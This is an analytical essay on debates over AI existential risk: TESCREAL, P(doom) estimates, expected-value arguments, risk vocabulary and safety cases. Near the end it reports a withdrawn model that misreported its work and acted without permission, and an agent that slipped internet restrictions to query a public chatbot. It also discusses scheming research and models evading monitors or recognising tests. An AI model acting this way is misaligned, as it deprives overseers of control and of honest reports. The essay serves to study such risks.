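The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres see a shared ideology behind both the hopes and the fears about AI. They call it TESCREAL, after transhumanism, extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Broadly, these movements want to improve or replace the human body, spread new kinds of minds through space, reason more accurately, do the most good, and give great weight to the far future. Gebru and Torres's 2024 paper traces the moral outlook behind the pursuit of human-level AI to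 Anglo-American eugenics, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Ozy Brennan agrees that many people in Silicon Valley share assumptions they rarely notice. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both think that the future will soon become very strange and that AI will largely decide it. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI but reject transhumanism. Globaia, however, notes in a guide to Gebru and Torres's paper that they are criticizing the ideologies, and that not everyone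 associated with these ideologies accepts every part.

Torres also charges that the bundle is a secular religion. Brennan replies that atheists have looked for meaning in improving the world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and is in favour of religion if working together for a better world makes a group religious. Brennan argues that the real disagreement is factual. People who believe that AI might kill everyone within 30 years will worry about it, while others will worry more about something else, such as climate change.

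The bundle explains very little about anyone's P(doom), because it includes both Andreessen, whose estimate is 0%, and Yudkowsky, whose estimate is 95%. It may explain why both men take the arrival of superintelligence seriously. If they are wrong about that, many people on both sides of the argument share the error, and comparing their estimates won't reveal it.

Gebru also says that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) tested this claim by dividing it into four supposed effects of talk about existential risk: it increases investment, lets executives dominate the debate, helps companies direct attention to the future, and leads politicians to legislate for distant dangers. For each effect, they asked whether it happens, whether the talk causes it, and whether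 it would distract anyone from present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues found the claim that warnings of AI catastrophe distract from present harms "largely unsupported". Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear of AI. California's governor signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks, while the critics would predict the opposite. Executives in other industries, such as tobacco, have usually played risks down. These are good reasons to doubt the claim, but a few examples from 2023 and 2024 can't rule out a smaller distraction, which Swoboda and colleagues accept is possible. Risto Uuk, a co-author, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for the pause in AI training, so readers who discount research because of who funds it have the same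 reason to discount this paper.

### Origin and truth

Someone who rejects a belief because of where it came from commits the genetic fallacy. A man who fears flying because of a film he saw as a child may still be on an unsafe plane. But a belief's origin matters to people who have to take it on trust, because it affects how much they can learn from hearing it.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI poses a serious danger, and then hears that most safety researchers are alarmed. How much she should change her estimate depends on how likely the researchers would be to sound alarmed if there were no serious danger.

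| Chance of alarm if the danger is serious | Chance of alarm if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Her new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 3 | 25% |
| 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 11% |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 10% |

If selection and loyalty would make researchers sound alarmed whether or not AI is dangerous, she learns almost nothing from their alarm. But even in the last row, she ends up at the 10% she started with. To go below that, she would need evidence that AI is safe, and the researchers' biases are not evidence of that.

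She doesn't have to rely on testimony alone. Researchers publish arguments and experiments, which outsiders can examine whatever the researchers' motives. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues did this in a 2025 paper, quoted by Transformer, on studies of "scheming", in which AI systems pursue hidden aims. They saw a risk that a small, close-knit group of worried researchers would find scheming because they expected it, as researchers in the 1970s had found language in the gestures of apes. According to Transformer, they took the danger seriously and wanted more rigorous research. A stricter experiment could show whether the scheming studies were mistaken, but an account of the researchers' friendships and funding could not.

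Narayanan and Kapoor sensibly argue that nobody should reject the safety community's views for being unorthodox, but nobody should defer to them either. The same applies to a company's claim that its product is safe, since its employees also chose their jobs, share friends and depend on the same source of money.

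## Whether decisions should rest on the numbers

Governments have to decide what to do about AI before the experts agree, because leaving the companies alone is also a decision. Narayanan and Kapoor think that no P(doom) estimate should determine what governments do. They consider the estimates unreliable, but they also make a political argument that would apply even if an estimate were correct.

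### Reasons that citizens could accept

In their essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor start from the liberal democratic principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who publishes odds on a horse race doesn't have to explain them, because people can ignore the odds, but they can't ignore a law. A minister who acts on a forecaster's probability must be able to explain it to the public, which she can do only if the forecaster has explained it to her.

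Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of restricting open AI models, which anyone can download and run. The restriction would mainly burden the companies that release these models and the people who build on them. An expert estimate of a 5% risk doesn't give a small software company a reason to accept that burden. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasts of existential risk as academic work, or as an aid to companies making their own decisions.

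The argument succeeds against restrictions justified only by a number, but it doesn't rule out all restrictions. A minister could show the software company an experiment in which a model behaved dangerously, and explain why she expects more capable models to do worse. The company might still disagree, but it would have reasons to answer. People who might be harmed by a dangerous AI system can also demand reasons from a state that permits it, and "the risk is negligible" is a controversial belief too. Governments already forbid companies to sell new medicines until trials show the medicines are reasonably safe. The principle requires reasons for whatever a government does, and doesn't by itself favour leaving AI alone.

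Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the existential risk. One of the essay's readers asked how they could be confident of this if nobody can estimate that risk. Narayanan and Kapoor promised to defend the claim in a later essay, and it may be right, but it is also a judgement about what makes a catastrophe more or less likely. If the estimates are too unreliable to support a ban, they can't show that a ban is unnecessary either.

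### Sums dominated by extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about using P(doom) estimates in cost-benefit calculations. These calculations usually find a policy's expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. If extinction counts as the loss of everyone who might ever live, it can outweigh everything else in the sum.

If 10 million billion people could live in the future, a project that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would save 10,000 lives on average, and would rank above a vaccination programme certain to save 9,000. Nobody could detect a change of one in a trillion, so supporters of almost any project could claim that it makes one. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs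 any finite loss. They think such reasoning strongly influences the AI safety community.

A government can avoid this problem by counting only the eight billion people alive today. The project would then save less than a hundredth of a life on average, but a 1% risk of killing everyone would still mean 80 million expected deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that a government that believed the 1% estimate would take drastic steps, such as stopping AI development, on very little evidence. The difficulty here is knowing whether to believe the estimate. This differs from Pascal's worry, because it is reasonable to take a 1% chance of eight billion deaths very seriously.

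In *x-risk agnosticism*, the philosopher Richard Chappell argues that people who don't know what to believe should still support some spending on existential risks. Some of the reasonable ways to estimate these risks give alarming results, and a person who can't rule those out has to give them some weight. For example, if she gives 90% weight to a view that puts the risk at 0.01% and 10% weight to a view that puts it at 10%, her overall estimate is about 1%, nearly all of it from the view she thinks is probably wrong.

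Chappell's own estimate for all existential risks this century is about 1%, though he admits that his numbers are "basically made-up". He rejects spending 99.9% of the world's resources on these risks but thinks 0.001% would be too little. He is right that ignorance doesn't justify ignoring a danger. But his method gives little indication of how large the danger is, because the 10% weight in the example needs as much support as any P(doom). Someone who gave the alarming view a weight of 0.1% would get an estimate of 0.02%.

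### Price's argument from the *Challenger* disaster

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Huw Price argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He therefore thinks modest evidence is enough to take a very large possible harm seriously.

His main example is the decision to launch the Space Shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. The day before the launch, forecasters expected temperatures below freezing. Roger Boisjoly and four other engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the rubber seals in the booster rockets, argued for hours that launching would be too dangerous. Boisjoly had warned of a catastrophe in a memo six months earlier. Thiokol's managers at first recommended a delay, but NASA officials objected, and one of them asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" The managers then overruled their engineers.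 The seals failed and all seven crew members died.

The engineers did not need an exact probability to be right about the launch. Losing the shuttle and its crew was much worse than a short delay would have been, so even a fairly small chance of failure was a good reason to wait. Price adds that the burden of proof should depend on which mistake would be worse. He borrows two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms examine many people who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because sending home someone who has had one could be fatal. Criminal courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent.

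Price would treat warnings about AI like a suspected heart attack, and he criticizes the journal *Nature* for an editorial that called them fearmongering. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others, which is closer to the rule in a criminal court. The two positions are more compatible than they seem. A doctor who suspects a heart attack orders tests but doesn't operate on everyone with chest pain. Similarly, Price's principle is a good reason to fund research and inspections, while Narayanan and Kapoor mainly oppose a ban.

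The *Challenger* case gives weaker support to measures that require large sacrifices. Boisjoly's team had worked on the part that failed, whereas experts on AI disagree about whether there is a serious danger, as Price acknowledges. A long delay to AI would also mean giving up far more than a few days' wait for warmer weather did. And Price picked a warning that proved correct, while a fair test of the principle would also count the warnings that proved wrong and what people gave up because of them.

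Price suggests commercial flying, which has about one serious accident for every 10 million flights, as a very crude safety standard for AI. He treats this rate as an upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could wipe out humanity. If the loss equaled 100 years of the world's economic output, a risk of one in 10 million would cost 0.001% of one year's output on average, or roughly a billion dollars. That would pay for a lot of research, but it would not justify giving up a technology that might be worth trillions.

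One objection is that a principle like Price's would forbid almost anything, since people can always imagine a large enough disaster. Philosophers call the extreme case "Pascal's mugging", after a story about a stranger who demands money and threatens an enormous harm that the victim can't rule out. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. They are, but a mugger could also claim a probability of 10%. The reply works only if there is some reason to believe the claimed probability, so Price still needs the evidence about AI that his critics say is missing.

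### When a rough estimate is enough

A decision-maker often doesn't need to know the risk exactly. She needs to know whether it is above the level at which a measure becomes worth its cost. Suppose that a safety measure costs 1% of one year's world output, and that a catastrophe would destroy the equivalent of 100 years of output. The measure is worth its cost if

share of the risk removed × probability of catastrophe × 100 years > 0.01 years

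| Share of the risk that the measure removes | Worth its cost if the risk is above | If the risk is 0.38% | If the risk is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.01% | yes | yes |
| A tenth | 0.1% | yes | yes |
| A hundredth | 1% | no | yes |
| A thousandth | 10% | no | no |

The last two columns use the 2022 tournament's medians for extinction by AI. The superforecasters and the AI experts should both support the measure if it removes a tenth of the risk, and both should reject it if it removes a thousandth. Their disagreement about the risk matters only for measures in between, such as one that removes a hundredth. So an estimate that is uncertain by a factor of eight can be good enough for some decisions but not for others.

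The calculation needs two other figures that are at least as uncertain as the risk. One is the size of the loss. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that "doom" can mean anything from extinction to a loss of control. If the loss were worth 20 years of output instead of 100, every threshold in the table would be five times as high.

The other is the measure's effect. Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers pointed out that a policymaker needs to know how much an intervention would change the risk, which can't be learned from a P(doom). A measure might even increase the risk, for example by moving AI development to a country with weaker rules. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a measure removes a tenth of the risk and a 40% chance that it adds a tenth. On average it removes only a fiftieth, which raises the threshold from 0.1% to 0.5%, and the two groups disagree again.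 If harm and benefit were equally likely, the measure would not be worth its cost at any level of risk. For many decisions, experts could learn more by studying what the proposed measures would do than by continuing to argue about the probability of catastrophe.

### How much risk a planner would accept

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask how much of the risk an ideal planner, acting for everybody, would accept in return for faster economic growth. They do not estimate the risk itself.

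The planner has two options. In one, people stay in control and the economy grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over. If the AI's aims match humanity's, the economy grows by 30% a year, and if they don't, everyone dies immediately. The planner adds up people's future well-being, gives less weight to later years (by 3% a year in the main case), and counts extinction as zero. Let W₀ be the total if people stay in control and W₁ the total if a well-meaning AI takes over. The planner will accept a probability of extinction, p, as long as (1 − p) × W₁ is greater than W₀, which means that p must be below

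1 − W₀/W₁

The answer depends overwhelmingly on what economists call risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra wealth stops making people better off.

| Risk aversion | What extra wealth is worth | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | each doubling of consumption adds more than the last | anything short of certainty |
| 1 | each doubling adds the same amount | 45% |
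| 1.5 | well-being approaches a ceiling | 0.28% |
| 2 | well-being approaches a ceiling faster | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5 because most studies of individual behavior find values above 1. They conclude that people should build such an AI only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28%.

That figure also depends on an assumption about how much people consume today. The model measures consumption in multiples of the minimum that people need to survive, and the published results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With a risk aversion of 1.5, a person's well-being is 2 − 2/√C, where C is consumption. At 47,000 this comes to 1.99, close to the upper limit of 2. In the model, people therefore already have more than 99% of the well-being that any amount of wealth could give them, so the planner refuses to risk it.

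Few people would say they live at 47,000 times subsistence. If the starting value is 50 and everything else stays the same, the formula gives a highest acceptable risk of 8.8%. The tournament's figures of 0.38% and 3% exceed the original limit of 0.28% but not the new one. (The comparison is loose, because the tournament's figures are for extinction by 2100 and the model's limits are for extinction at the moment of takeover.) So a government can't use the model to decide whether to build superintelligence, though the model does show that the answer depends on how much better life could get as well as on the danger.

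Growiec and Prettner also calculate what the planner would pay for safety if nobody could stop AI development. Even with a risk aversion of 1, at which the planner would accept a 45% risk, it would give up 87.5% of all consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds, because growth of 30% a year would return consumption to its original level within about eight years. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. That conclusion is more convincing than the 0.28% figure because it holds whether the planner's risk aversion is high or low, but it assumes that spending can reduce the risk.

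Growiec and Prettner's model leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer, which many people who worry about takeover would choose. They also acknowledge that real people, probably a few political leaders and heads of AI companies, will make the decision rather than an ideal planner. These leaders may be unusually willing to take risks.

### Words in place of numbers

Sherman Kent's colleagues at the CIA disagreed about what "serious possibility" meant, and the intelligence analyst Richards Heuer described a similar result among NATO officers in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Researchers gave 23 officers a set of sentences that differed only in their expressions of probability, such as "highly unlikely", and asked what percentage each one implied. The officers mostly agreed about "better than even" but disagreed widely about the other phrases.

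AI companies now use such words to rate the dangers of their own products. In 2026, for example, Anthropic raised its rating of a risk posed by its models from "very low" to "low". A reader can tell that Anthropic thinks the risk has grown, but not whether it has doubled or become a hundred times as large. One solution is to define each word. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for a probability of at most 10%. But that definition would cover both 0.38% and 3%, and so hide the disagreement that matters in the break-even example. Ratings for catastrophes would need much finer divisions at the low end.

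Words such as "High" are more useful when a company has decided in advance how it will act on them. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a "Critical" level, it also promises safeguards during development. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra models might have a critical level of cyberattack capability. It required its strictest security for work on the models and kept many computing jobs paused until those jobs met the new standard.

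Officials can do little with a P(doom), partly because it has no fixed consequence, as OpenAI's levels do. But those levels describe what a model can do, and someone still has to judge how likely it is to do harm once the safeguards are in place. The phrase "sufficiently minimized" leaves that judgement to the company. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve AI companies with policies of this general kind and describes their purpose as keeping risks at an "acceptable level", which raises the same difficulty.

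### What could replace a single number

Analysts can also describe how a catastrophe might happen without giving its probability. In 2025 the research institute RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examined nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and geoengineering (deliberate changes to the Earth's climate) as ways AI might kill everyone. According to The Sociable, the study found that extinction was not plausible in any of these scenarios unless somebody or something intended it, and that even a deliberate attempt would face major obstacles. It also warned that an attacker might combine several methods. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the study's lead author describes pandemics and nuclear war as more tangible concerns than AI doom.

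A government can learn from a scenario study what to protect. But the word "plausible" in RAND's conclusion is still a judgement of likelihood, and the study doesn't estimate how likely an AI system is to want people dead. A reader who thinks a superintelligence would probably see humans as an obstacle will find the study much less reassuring than one who doesn't. It also covers only extinction, not a takeover that leaves people alive.

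A government that can't agree on the risk could instead look for the kind of policy Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, one that suits a range of estimates and would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible. One candidate is better biological surveillance and early warning, which would also help against natural epidemics. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) propose this, among other preparations, in *Infinite Potential*, which draws on RAND exercises exploring how the US government might respond to a crisis involving advanced AI.

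Suppose that biological surveillance costs 0.1% of one year's world output, saves 0.2% by catching ordinary epidemics early, and removes a thousandth of the risk from AI. A long halt to AI development costs 50% of a year's output and removes half the risk. As before, a catastrophe would destroy 100 years of output. The table shows each policy's net benefit as a percentage of one year's output.

| Policy | If the risk is 0.01% | If the risk is 1% | If the risk is 10% |
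|---|---|---|---|
| Biological surveillance | +0.1 | +0.2 | +1.1 |
| Long halt to AI development | −49.5 | 0 | +450 |

Surveillance is worthwhile at every level of risk, so people who disagree about AI can all support it. But if the risk is 10%, a government that relies on surveillance alone gives up an enormous benefit. The reader who asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be so confident also said that policies should be helpful if the risk is high. Surveillance would be helpful then, but far from enough. The decision about a halt, unlike the one about surveillance, depends on whether the risk is above 1%. Someone also has to choose which levels of risk to include in the table, and nobody would consider a halt if the last column were left out.

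Companies and regulators can base other decisions on things they can measure now. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after testing it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s report that the model was less honest than its predecessor with users about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to go ahead with a task without permission. OpenAI didn't need a P(doom) to decide this, and people who disagree completely about takeover could accept the decision.

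A law could work similarly. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes that the company wants mandatory national safety rules based on what AI systems can do. Such rules could require safeguards once a model passes a test, and a company could check for itself whether they apply, which partly meets the demand for reasons that citizens can accept. But legislators would have to set the threshold, and for that they would need some idea of how often models that pass the test go on to cause harm. A test also provides weaker evidence about later systems, especially if they can recognize that they are being tested.

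The most ambitious alternative is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other industries where accidents can kill people already use safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any large training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge in each generation of models. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier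 AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes.

A simple safety case for a training run might rest on two claims, that the model can't reach the internet and that a monitoring system would alert the staff in time if it did. Critics can examine each claim separately. They would have good reason to challenge the first, because an OpenAI agent had found a gap in the company's internet restrictions that same month and used it to query a public chatbot.

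If the restrictions and the monitor each fail in one of every hundred escape attempts, both will fail together in one of every 10,000, provided their failures are independent. But the failures may be connected, as those of a reactor's pumps can be, because a model clever enough to find a gap in the restrictions may also be clever enough to hide its actions from the monitor. The combined failure rate could then be close to one in a hundred. Whoever approves the training run has to judge which figure is closer to the truth, and how many attempts the model will make, before calling the run acceptably safe.
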